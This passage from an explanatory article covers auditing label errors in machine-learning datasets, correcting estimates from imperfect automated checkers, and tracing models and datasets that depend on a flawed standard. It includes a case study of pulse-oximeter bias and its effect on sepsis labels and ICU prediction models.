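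The 5.8% is a minimum, because the workers never saw the other 89% of the images. To find out what the program had missed, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and one flagged image from each category that had any. They spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5. They found that 41% of the flagged images were mislabelled, but so were 16% of the unflagged ones. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the total, that 16% adds about 14 percentage points, which brings the overall error rate close to 20%. An audit that starts with flagged items therefore also needs a random sample of the unflagged ones.

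Correcting the labels did not change how the 34 ImageNet models ranked on the test set as a whole, but it did change how they ranked on the mislabelled images. Workers had agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 images, about 2.9% of the test set after images with no agreed label were removed. On those images alone, correcting the labels moved NASNet-large from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then raised the share of these images by removing correctly labelled ones at random. When their share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels.

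The choice of images may have affected this result. A ResNet-50 picked out the images with suspect labels, and an image was included in the 1,428 only if workers agreed with the model's alternative label. This probably gave an advantage to networks that make similar predictions. But the finding that large models reproduce more of the old wrong labels is consistent with the results on RVL-CDIP, where human reviewers chose the corrections.

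### Newer ways to find suspects

In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (ALED), Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) look for wrong labels using a network's internal values instead of its final probabilities. They argue that the last layer is the part most likely to memorise wrong labels, so they take the values just before it, reduce them to a few dimensions, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class in a way that outliers barely affect. They flag an item as suspect if its values are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its given one.

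They tested ALED by flipping 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images. On chest X-rays, with one type of network, ALED found 84.7% of the flipped labels and confident learning found 42.3%. But only 84% of the labels ALED flagged were real errors, compared with 94% for confident learning. On a small set of breast scans, neither method found more than 8% of the flipped labels. The tests used random flips in two-class problems, so they don't show whether ALED can find the systematic errors that confident learning missed on RVL-CDIP.

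Models that did not learn from the labels under audit should help more with those. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used such models to check BIRD and Spider, benchmarks in which a model turns an English question into a database query. Four language models from different companies each write a query, and the system compares the structure and results of each with those of the reference query. It uses patterns of agreement to estimate how far to trust each signal, without human labels. On 298 tasks that people had checked, its F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a simple majority vote of the four models. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right.

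The argument for such a system is that several models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If four models are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four give the same wrong answer is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. Language models' errors are far from independent, so the real chance is presumably higher. Still, a manual audit of 200 random BIRD tasks found 68 wrong (34%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 41%), which is compatible with the system's estimate of 37% for the whole development set. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with that many errors, the benchmark can't reliably rank two systems less than about 5 points apart, and the leaders are separated by 1 to 3 points.

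Language models can also be used just to point human reviewers to likely errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two datasets for translating English into formal logic, where about 42% of the items examined were faulty. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that no single error detector is best in every case, so its method learns how to weight several detectors for each dataset.

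### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors in a dataset, wrongly flags 5% of the good items, and flags 14% of all items. If the true error rate is π, the flags come from two sources:

0.14 = 0.80 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.12.

Suppose a checker flags 140 of 1,000 items. It catches 80% of bad items (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of good items alone (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 5% of good items. To correct for these errors, subtract the 5% from the 14% flagged, then divide by 75%, the difference between 80% and 5%. The result is that 12% of the items are wrong: the checker has flagged 96 of the 120 bad items and 44 of the 880 good ones. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026)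 derives it for language models that grade answers.

Both rates have to come from items whose true status is known, and any uncertainty in them carries over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the checker has gone through 10,000 items and its rates come from 100 known errors and 100 known good items, the interval around 12% runs from roughly 7% to 17%. Most of the width comes from the false-flag rate, because it applies to the good items, which are the large majority. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the trusted labels. Here the best division is about 160 good items and 40 bad ones, which narrows the interval to 7.5% to 16.5%. But labelling 200 random items and counting the errors would give an interval just as narrow,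 so this checker saves no work.

The correction becomes worthwhile when the checker is more accurate or when one set of trusted labels can serve many audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and it acknowledges the assumption that the rates are the same across all pairs.

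That assumption can be badly wrong. On RVL-CDIP's test pages, confident learning with LayoutLMv3 flagged 2.2% of all pages and about 1.1% of the correctly labeled ones. With its actual sensitivity of 10.5%, the formula gives an error rate of 12%, in line with the manual review. With a sensitivity of 80%, roughly what ALED achieved on random flips in chest X-rays, the formula would give 1.4% for the same flags.

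The formula is also unstable when a checker can hardly tell good items from bad, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the checker catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of good items, the denominator is 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the share of items flagged moves the estimate by 20 points. If a checker flags nothing, the dataset may be clean or the checker may be missing the errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, in which a language model found no failures in a batch of work by AI agents, and concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on the true failure rate.

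### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method for the same situation. It can estimate an average, such as an error rate, and also other quantities such as regression coefficients. In its simplest form,

estimate = average cheap label in the large set + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the small set.

Say the checker flags 14% of 10,000 items. Reviewers label another 500, drawn at random from the same dataset, and find that 11% are wrong. The checker flags 13% of those 500, which is 2 points too high, so the estimate for the dataset is 14% − 2% = 12%.

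*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the checker's labels by a weight λ in both places. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the checker's labels are biased. Setting λ to 0 ignores the checker. With the error rates from the earlier example, 500 trusted labels alone give an interval of ±2.8 points. Adding the checker reduces this to ±2.4 with λ = 1 and to ±2.1 with the best λ, about 0.63. Reaching ±2.1 without the checker would take about 940 trusted labels.

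The saving depends on how closely the cheap labels follow the trusted ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the number of trusted labels beforehand, and warns that people who treat cheap labels as trusted will plan for too few trusted ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) covers evaluations with many tasks and only a handful of trusted labels for each. It uses labels from related tasks to recalibrate the cheap ones, which can shorten the intervals considerably.

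The trusted items must resemble the rest of the dataset. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the trusted items have a different mix, for example more errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case if the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the trusted items as on the rest. Drawing the trusted items at random from the dataset under audit avoids the problem for both methods.

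### Shared mistakes and disputed answers

Neither method can correct an error in the trusted labels. Checkers with the same training and instructions as the original annotators are likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement with the old labels will look like confirmation. In November 2025 the BIRD team released a new version of its development set after a review by five PhD students and industry engineers. It still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found in their random sample. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty and tedium of the work, which affect reviewers as much as annotators. The two teams may also have disagreed about what counts as an error.

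Automatic checks can also share errors with the standard they test. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that a benchmark's reference answers share with the replay used to verify them. Rechecking can introduce new mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found a question in MMLU-Redux, an expert revision of the MMLU knowledge test, where the reviewer had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

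Sometimes checkers disagree because an item has no single right answer. The experts rejected 16% of the unflagged ImageNet images. Of these, more than half showed both the labelled object and the one the model had proposed, and the experts simply preferred the model's label in only a fifth. An audit that reports all of these as "wrong" gives a much higher figure than one that counts only labels with a clear replacement. Differences in definition and method help explain why published error rates for BIRD range from about 7% to more than 50%. One solution is to keep the doubtful items separate. HLE-Verified, a revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain.

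## Finding the models, datasets and evaluations that use a standard

Once an audit has shown how large an error is, someone has to find out which models, datasets and evaluations it affects. Very few standards come with a list of their users, so this takes some investigation.

### Building the list

The search starts with everything that uses the standard directly: models that take its values as input, datasets that take their labels from it, tests that score against it, and rules with a cut-off based on it. The next step is to find out how people have used the output of each one. They may have trained another model on its predictions, filtered or labelled a dataset with it, or chosen one model over another because of its score. This step is repeated for everything it turns up, and the search ends when the revision's effect is too small to change anyone's decision.

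It helps to treat the list as a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever uses it. The graph below is for an imaginary hospital whose kidney formula gives values that are too high.

| Node | Depends on | Role of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kidney formula (eGFR) | – | the standard itself |
| 2. Dose rule: halve a drug's dose if eGFR is below 30 | 1 | cut-off |
| 3. Risk equation: estimates the five-year risk of kidney failure | 1 | input, and cut-off for who gets a score |
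| 4. Referral rule: refer patients whose risk is above 3% | 3 | cut-off, through the risk score |
| 5. Eye network: detects kidney disease in photographs of the eye | 1 | training label |
| 6. Eye test set: photographs with a diagnosis based on eGFR | 1 | answer key |
| 7. Phone app: a small network that learned from the eye network's outputs and won its place by its score on the eye test set | 5, 6 | training label and answer key |
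| 8. Staffing forecast: predicts clinic visits from the number of referrals | 4 | input |

When the laboratory switches to a better formula, the dose rule, risk equation, referral rule and staffing forecast give different results without anyone changing them. The eye network and the phone app keep the old error, giving the same answer for the same photograph until somebody retrains them. The app is the easiest to overlook because its developers never handled an eGFR value, and a search of their training data for "eGFR" would find nothing.

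The staffing forecast shows where to stop the search. Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 patients a year and the new formula raises the number of patients scoring above 3% from 600 to 660. If each extra patient comes once, that adds 60 visits. A forecast for a whole outpatient department with 60,000 visits would change by 0.1%. If that forecast is usually off by 4%, the hospital can ignore the change, both in the forecast and in everything that depends on it. But if the forecast covers only a kidney clinic with 1,200 visits, the change is 5%, and the search should continue.

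Averages can also hide changes within groups. With shifts like those at Stanford (10% down for Black patients, 5% up for everyone else), the average change would be zero in a clinic where a third of the patients are Black. The number of referrals might hardly change, even though different people would get them. It is worth checking the effect in each group separately before dropping a branch of the graph.

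### Undeclared consumers

Even inside one organisation, the list will have gaps. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the long-term maintenance costs of machine learning, based on experience at Google. One problem it names is "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. This happens easily when a model writes its predictions to a shared file or database. Another team starts reading them without telling the maintainers, who then can't warn that team about a change.

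Access logs are more reliable than people's memories for finding what uses a standard. A hospital can put the new eGFR values in a new database column, leave the old column in place for a while, and check the logs to see which programs still read the old one. This finds only live connections, so it will miss a spreadsheet that somebody exported two years ago.

Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many dependents both missed. Suppose a code search finds 40 dependents, the access logs list 30, and 20 are on both lists. The logs then include half of the dependents that the code search found. If they also include half of all dependents, the total is 60. The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is likely to be too low for software, because a dependent that is hard to find by one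 method is often hard to find by the other.

### Model lineage on Hugging Face

Outside one's own organisation, tracing depends on what other people write down, because there are no access logs. Most public models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the tags on 1,922,385 of its models. Only 29.6% had a tag naming a base model, the earlier model that the developers had adapted, and 7.1% had one naming a training dataset. Some developers start from scratch and have no base model to name, but every trained model learned from some data.

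Models that people download have better records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found a dataset for 39.35% of them. The share was 64.93% among models that linked to a research paper and 35.35% among the rest.

The effect of missing parent names compounds along a chain. If 80% of adapted models named their parent, which would be a big improvement, one could trace only 41% (0.8⁴) of four-step chains back to the beginning.

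Some of the worst figures in the study by Erfan and colleagues probably reflect their software. The tool they used to turn each model's page into a structured record found no evaluation metrics for any of the 97,940 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and found metrics in over 90% of them. This smaller sample is favourable, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models on the site have no card, but the two samples don't differ enough to explain a zero. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear.

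### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The most detailed study of how datasets spread is *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, in which Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) followed three datasets for recognising faces or tracking people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. The creators of the last two took them offline in April 2019, after critics objected that the people in the pictures had never consented. Anyone trying to recall a dataset because of faulty labels, rather than lack of consent, would face the same difficulties.

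The researchers first listed datasets and models that others had derived from the three originals. They then collected papers that cited an original or one of the better-known derivatives, and read a sample of 946. In the papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. They had sampled about a fifth of the papers on each, so the full number must be several hundred. Some of that research may have started before the withdrawals.

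Few of these uses involved the files that the creators had removed. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses were of derived datasets. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 were of the original, 17 of derived datasets and 26 of models already trained on it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes one example. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, along with models trained on it, for a 2019 competition. That version was still available after Microsoft had removed the original.

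Neither team asked people to stop using the data when it announced the withdrawal. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". The team behind Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did ask users to stop and to delete their copies.

Citations are a poor way to find a dataset's users. Peng and colleagues found 142 papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, the most popular derivative of DukeMTMC. Of these, 63 cited only the paper that introduced the derivative, so a search for citations of the original would have missed 44%. The researchers couldn't identify the dataset used in 42 of 446 papers. Seven papers mentioned only a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M, and several such versions exist. These counts also leave out companies that use a dataset without publishing anything. Copies of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and test sets derived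 from ImageNet have spread in much the same way.

There is little later evidence on whether use has declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The drop may be due as much to different search methods as to any change in use. Peng and colleagues looked for types of model that people commonly train on MS-Celeb-1M, while the later team searched Google for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that call it "ms1m", a common abbreviation.

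### Records that help with tracing

Several kinds of record could make this work easier, though none of them covers measurement well.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a list of questions for the creators of a dataset to answer. One asks whether anything about the labelling might affect later uses, and the answer is the right place to mention a known weakness in a standard. Another asks for a list of the papers or systems that use the dataset. In the worked example, for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the answer is a link to a web page of published results. That page would list people who tested a model on the dataset in the specified way, but not anyone who used the faces to build another dataset.

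Model cards give similar information about models, mostly as free text. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed more than 1.2 million cards on Hugging Face and found a median length of about 238 words. A program can't reliably extract the source of a model's labels from these cards, even when the developer has mentioned it.

A persistent identifier, such as the DOI that journals assign to papers, lets people search for a dataset even when it goes by different names. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had one. An identifier shows which dataset somebody used, but not whether they used the original or corrected labels, unless the corrected set has its own identifier or version number.

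Bills of materials come closest to a dependency graph. Software companies use these machine-readable lists of components to find out, for example, which of their products contain a library with a security hole. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX added AI and Dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in April 2024. The AI profile has room for a model's data sources, evaluation metrics and limitations. The Dataset profile covers the data's origin, collection, processing and known biases. A record's author could describe the labelling there, but doesn't have to. To conform to SPDX's *Dataset* specification, a record needs only one declared licence and one concluded licence (the one its author thinks really applies) for each dataset.

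CycloneDX records the models that a model descends from, the datasets it uses and its performance. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* is a text-to-speech model with a word error rate of 3.2%. The record gives a confidence interval for that figure but doesn't name the test set. It gives a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT" for the training data, but doesn't identify who transcribed the speech or the rules they followed. If somebody found an error in the transcripts, this record would show that the model had used the dataset, but not whether it had used the faulty version or whether the 3.2% also depended on that version.

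### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more than this from providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 10 covers how providers collect and label data and their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is close to requiring them to name the construct. Annex IV requires a technical file that describes the labelling procedures and any pre-trained systems from other companies.

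The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The article doesn't specify whether refitting a model to a revised formula would count as a significant change.

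Separate duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to a European Commission text on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share documents. These providers must document where their training and test data came from and how they filtered them, but the Act doesn't specifically mention labelling procedures for these models. In both cases the detailed file is for regulators, though some of it also goes to companies that build on general-purpose models. So a hospital or researcher can't simply look up which products used an old formula.

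### Deciding what to fix first

A long list of dependents needs an order. A rough measure of urgency is

harm per week of delay = decisions per week × share that the error changes × harm of each changed decision.

Harm that someone can still put right later should count for less.

In the imaginary hospital, suppose doctors write 300 prescriptions a week for the drug in the dose rule, and the old formula gives the wrong dose in 1% of them. Those three wrong doses a week can't be undone. The referral rule misses 60 patients a year, or about one a week. Kidney disease usually progresses slowly, and the hospital can recalculate stored blood results and invite those patients in, so most of this harm is recoverable. The phone app wrongly reassures 1% of its 2,000 weekly users. Those 20 people miss only a suggestion to have a blood test, but the app keeps no names, so nobody can contact them later.

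Whether the dose rule or the app comes first depends on how many missed suggestions are as bad as one wrong dose. If the number is ten, the dose rule scores 30 against the app's 20 and comes first. If it is five, the dose rule scores 15 and the app comes first. People may disagree about the number, but it is better to debate it openly than to let the order depend on which team replies first.

The role a standard plays determines how long its error lasts. Switching the formula stops new wrong doses and most new missed referrals on the same day, although the risk equation may still need refitting. The app keeps reassuring 20 people a week until its developers retrain it. After the switch, it becomes the most urgent item on the list, even though it is two steps away from the formula.

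The answer key harms no patient directly, so how urgently it needs correcting depends on when somebody will next use it to choose a model. If the hospital is about to sign a five-year contract for the network with the best score, the test set needs correcting before it signs. Publishing a model is also hard to reverse. After MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, Peng and colleagues still found 20 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it.

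The most urgent item sometimes has to wait until others are repaired. If the app's developers retrain the app on the old eye network's outputs, it will learn the same errors again. They need corrected labels for the eye network, then a retrained eye network, and then a new app. They also need a corrected test set to check both. This could take months. In the meantime, they can suspend the app or tell users to have a blood test whatever result the app gives.

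Many dependents will be missing some of these figures. The safest approach is to use the worst plausible value until the owner supplies a more accurate one, because otherwise the systems with the poorest records would end up at the bottom of the list.

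## Measuring the effect of a biased input: pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in a patient's arteries that is carrying oxygen. Doctors and nurses act on the reading directly, and many hospital prediction models take it as an input. Intensive care units also take blood samples, often within minutes of a reading, that give a more accurate value, so researchers can measure how the oximeter's error affects a model.

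### How an oximeter works

The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a finger, and a sensor measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but by a nearly constant amount, while the arteries swell with every heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part and compares the two colours:

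R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

A higher R means less oxygen. Manufacturers convert R into a percentage with a curve derived from tests on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 gives 90% and an R of 0.68 gives 93%.

If skin pigment blocked a fixed share of each colour, it would not bias the reading, because the pulsing and steady parts of the signal would shrink equally. One proposed explanation for the bias is that the red lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs the shorter ones more. The light that reaches the blood then has a slightly longer wavelength than the one the curve is based on. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this light, so R falls and the reading rises. Dark skin also lets less light through, which makes the signal noisier. The choice of volunteers also matters. Martins,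 Matos and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (2024) that the original validation of oximeters did not cover a diverse population.

The reference measurement is arterial blood gas analysis. Someone draws blood from an artery, usually at the wrist, and a laboratory instrument measures its oxygen saturation directly. This is painful and gives a value for only one moment, so it can't replace the pulse oximeter.

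### Hidden hypoxaemia

Laboratory studies suggest that some pulse oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially when blood oxygen is low. This problem was known long before it was widely discussed. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cites a laboratory study that Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published in 2005.

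In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with oxygen saturation measured in blood samples from two groups of seriously ill adults. The oximeter showed 92 to 96% when the blood value was below 88% almost three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The researchers used the race in the hospital record as a stand-in for skin colour, as nearly all later studies of hospital records have done.

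In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) studied 87,971 hospital stays from five databases. They paired the first arterial sample of each stay with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it. They defined hidden hypoxaemia as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter read 88% or more, and found it in 6.9% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients and 4.9% of both Asian and White patients.

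The gap is smaller than Sjoding and colleagues found, probably partly because the definition of hidden hypoxaemia includes a patient with a reading of 88% and a blood value of 87%, a small error that any device will sometimes make. The difference between groups is easier to see in the reading at which the risk of hidden hypoxaemia reached 5%, which was 94% for White patients and 97% for Black patients. A doctor who treats 95% as safe for everybody therefore accepts a higher risk for Black patients.

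Patients with hidden hypoxaemia also did worse. Among White patients, 26.1% of those with it died in hospital, compared with 15.0% of those without. Among Black patients, the figures were 20.6% and 14.7%. The association remained after Wong and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and organ function. A day after the blood sample, organ failure scores averaged 7.2 in patients with hidden hypoxaemia and 6.3 in the others.

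These figures don't measure how much harm the wrong readings did. Low oxygen is dangerous whether or not anyone notices it, and everyone in the comparison group had a blood value of at least 88%. Isolating the effect of not noticing would require comparing these patients with others whose oxygen was equally low and whose oximeters showed it, but the study excluded oximeter readings below 88%. The paired readings may also not represent Black and White patients equally well, because doctors ordered an arterial sample in 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters and 2.8% of Black patients'.

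### From the reading to the sepsis label

A reading first affects treatment. Staff adjust the oxygen supply to keep the reading within a target range, so a patient whose oximeter reads 3 points too high tends to get less oxygen than they need.

The oximeter reading can also be used in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 points each. The respiratory score uses the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which requires a blood sample, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient is breathing. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* describes proposals to use the oximeter reading instead, either dividing it by the same fraction or converting it to a pressure with a table.

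Since 2016, the standard definition of sepsis has been an infection with a rise of at least two SOFA points. Researchers often create training labels for sepsis models by applying this definition to old hospital records. An oximeter reading can therefore affect a label even if the model doesn't take oxygen saturation as an input.

In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, the first revision of the score since 1996, using data on 3.34 million intensive care stays in nine countries. The revision makes oximeter readings an official substitute when no blood gas is available. Staff can divide the reading by the fraction of oxygen the patient is inhaling, provided the reading is below 98%, because near the top of the scale saturation hardly changes even when the oxygen pressure changes a lot.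 *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited* lists the cut-offs, which are the same for every patient and every device: a ratio of 300 or less earns one point and 250 or less earns two.

Suppose a patient with an infection had no SOFA points yesterday and is now breathing 38% oxygen. If the patient's true saturation is 94%, the ratio is 94/0.38 = 247, which scores two points and meets the definition of sepsis. If the oximeter shows 97%, the ratio is 255, which scores only one point and does not meet the definition. This change in diagnosis happens only when the patient is breathing between 37.6% and 38.8% oxygen, so it should be fairly rare.

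The oximeter's error may matter more through its effect on treatment. Suppose a patient's saturation is 90% but the oximeter shows 93%, so nobody gives extra oxygen. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the ratio of saturation to oxygen fraction is 443, and the patient scores zero. With a correct reading, a nurse might have given 32% oxygen and raised the saturation to 95%. The ratio would then have been 297, which earns a point. Correcting the reading in the record afterwards would not undo the error's effect on the oxygen fraction.

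Ranzani and colleagues did not test the new score separately by race. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, using data from 64,015 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The c-statistic for predicting death was 0.77 for White patients and ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across the recorded racial groups, and no group differed significantly from White patients. This is mildly reassuring about the score as a whole but is weak evidence about oximeters, because only one of the score's six parts is respiratory, and that part uses blood values rather than oximeter readings where they exist. The hospital also had no record of race for 14.3% of the patients, whose death rate was nearly twice the average.

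The revision affects a dataset of sepsis labels more than the oximeter error does. In one large American database, only 49% of patients had the same total under both versions, while 40% scored lower under the new one and 11% scored higher. Both versions will probably stay in use for some time. MDCalc's online calculator for doctors, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, warns that major guidelines have not yet adopted the new score and that it should not replace the original.

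### Two models that differ only in the oxygen measure

Martins and colleagues measured the effect on prediction models directly. They used BOLD, a dataset that combines three American intensive care databases and pairs oximeter readings with arterial blood values taken within five minutes of each other. Their extended version had 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients.

For each task they trained two versions of the same model, one with the oximeter reading and the other with the blood value. The versions were otherwise identical, with the same patients, training and test sets, settings and other inputs, which included age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier SOFA scores. They used ten-fold cross-validation and kept all of a patient's pairs on the same side of each split. They repeated the comparison with logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many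 decision trees. XGBoost generally did better, so they report its results in detail.

The models predicted three outcomes:

- death in hospital (24.0% of pairs)
- at least one respiratory SOFA point in the next 24 hours (41.6%)
- a rise of at least two points in the total SOFA score (23.8%)

The clearest effect was on recall, the share of actual cases that a model flags. Among pairs where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, recall for death fell from 0.63 to 0.59 when the model used the oximeter reading instead of the blood value.

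On the same pairs, the model with the oximeter reading had higher accuracy. A reading that is too high makes a patient look healthier, so the model predicts fewer deaths. Since most patients survive, more of its predictions are correct, even though it misses more of the people who die. Where the oximeter read too low, the pattern reversed. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the flawed readings improved predictions for the patients those readings put at risk.

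Across all patients, model performance often differed only marginally between oximeter readings and blood values, though the c-statistic was usually slightly higher with blood values. The differences followed no systematic pattern by race. Models performed somewhat worse for Asian patients with oximeter readings (on one task the F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.51), but the differences for Black patients, who had the highest rate of hidden hypoxaemia, were not statistically significant.

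### How to interpret the result

The absence of a racial pattern is less surprising given how much oximeter errors vary within each group. *Pulse Oximetry Measurement Error, Occult Hypoxemia, and Organ Dysfunction* (Jang and Suh, 2026) analysed 45,519 intensive care admissions in BOLD. Oximeters read 1.13 points too high on average in White patients and 1.76 points too high in Black patients, with standard deviations of 3.81 and 4.43. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the reading is at least 3 points too high in about 31% of White patients and 39% of Black patients. If recall dropped by 4 points in those patients and stayed the same in everyone else, it would differ between the two groups by only about 0.3 points, which an experiment with 3,397 Black patients could easily miss.

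Recall was almost certain to fall, because Martins and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference between the oximeter reading and the blood value. Where the reading is much higher, the model with the blood value gets a lower number, so it predicts a higher risk and flags more people. That would happen even if the oximeter's errors were purely random. The useful finding is that recall fell by four points, which is modest for errors this large, probably because the other inputs, including earlier SOFA scores, already contain much of the information about how ill a patient is.

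Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many combinations of group, task and performance measure. They also tested significance across ten folds with overlapping training sets, which tends to make p-values too small. The study is also limited because every patient had a blood test, which let doctors see the true value and act on it. A wrong reading may have worse consequences on ordinary wards.

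Jang and Suh's analysis is further evidence of the measurement error. After adjustment, the average error was 0.64 points larger in Black patients than in White patients, and the risk of hidden hypoxaemia (defined as a reading of at least 92% with a blood value below 88%) was 25% higher. But they used the same source data and did not train prediction models, so their analysis does not independently replicate the experiment.

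Other teams can copy the design wherever they have a standard and a reference measurement for the same cases. It is worth adding two comparisons that Martins and colleagues did not report:

| Model trained on | Model used with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oximeter readings | Oximeter readings | Performance today |
| Blood values | Blood values | Performance with a near-perfect oximeter, after refitting |
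| Oximeter readings | Blood values | A frozen model after better oximeters arrive |
| Blood values | Oximeter readings | A model developed on blood values and then used with ordinary oximeters |

The experiment covered the first two rows. The other two need only a second set of predictions from existing models, with no new data or training. The third row is the most relevant to a hospital about to buy new devices.

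### Why a fixed correction by race fails

Subtracting the average error of 1.76 points from every reading for Black patients in BOLD would reduce the typical error (the root mean square, which combines the average error and the spread) from 4.8 points to 4.4. Again assuming a bell curve, the correction would also make about 42% of the readings less accurate, because those readings were already too low or less than 0.9 points too high.

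The error also depends on the reading. In Wong and colleagues' data, when the oximeter showed 88%, the median blood value was 90.1% in Black patients and 90.0% in White patients, so there was almost no difference in the typical value for a racial correction to remove. However, blood values varied more among Black patients, and subtracting a constant would not reduce that variation.

Race is also a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within every racial group. Poor circulation, cold or thick skin, smoking and nail polish can all affect a reading. Accuracy also varies between devices. When it announced the draft guidance, the FDA said it expected some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant modification. Correcting the readings of such a device would introduce an error.

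To do better, an analyst would need to know each patient's skin tone and which device took each reading. Old hospital records rarely include skin tone and often don't identify the device.

### The FDA's draft guidance

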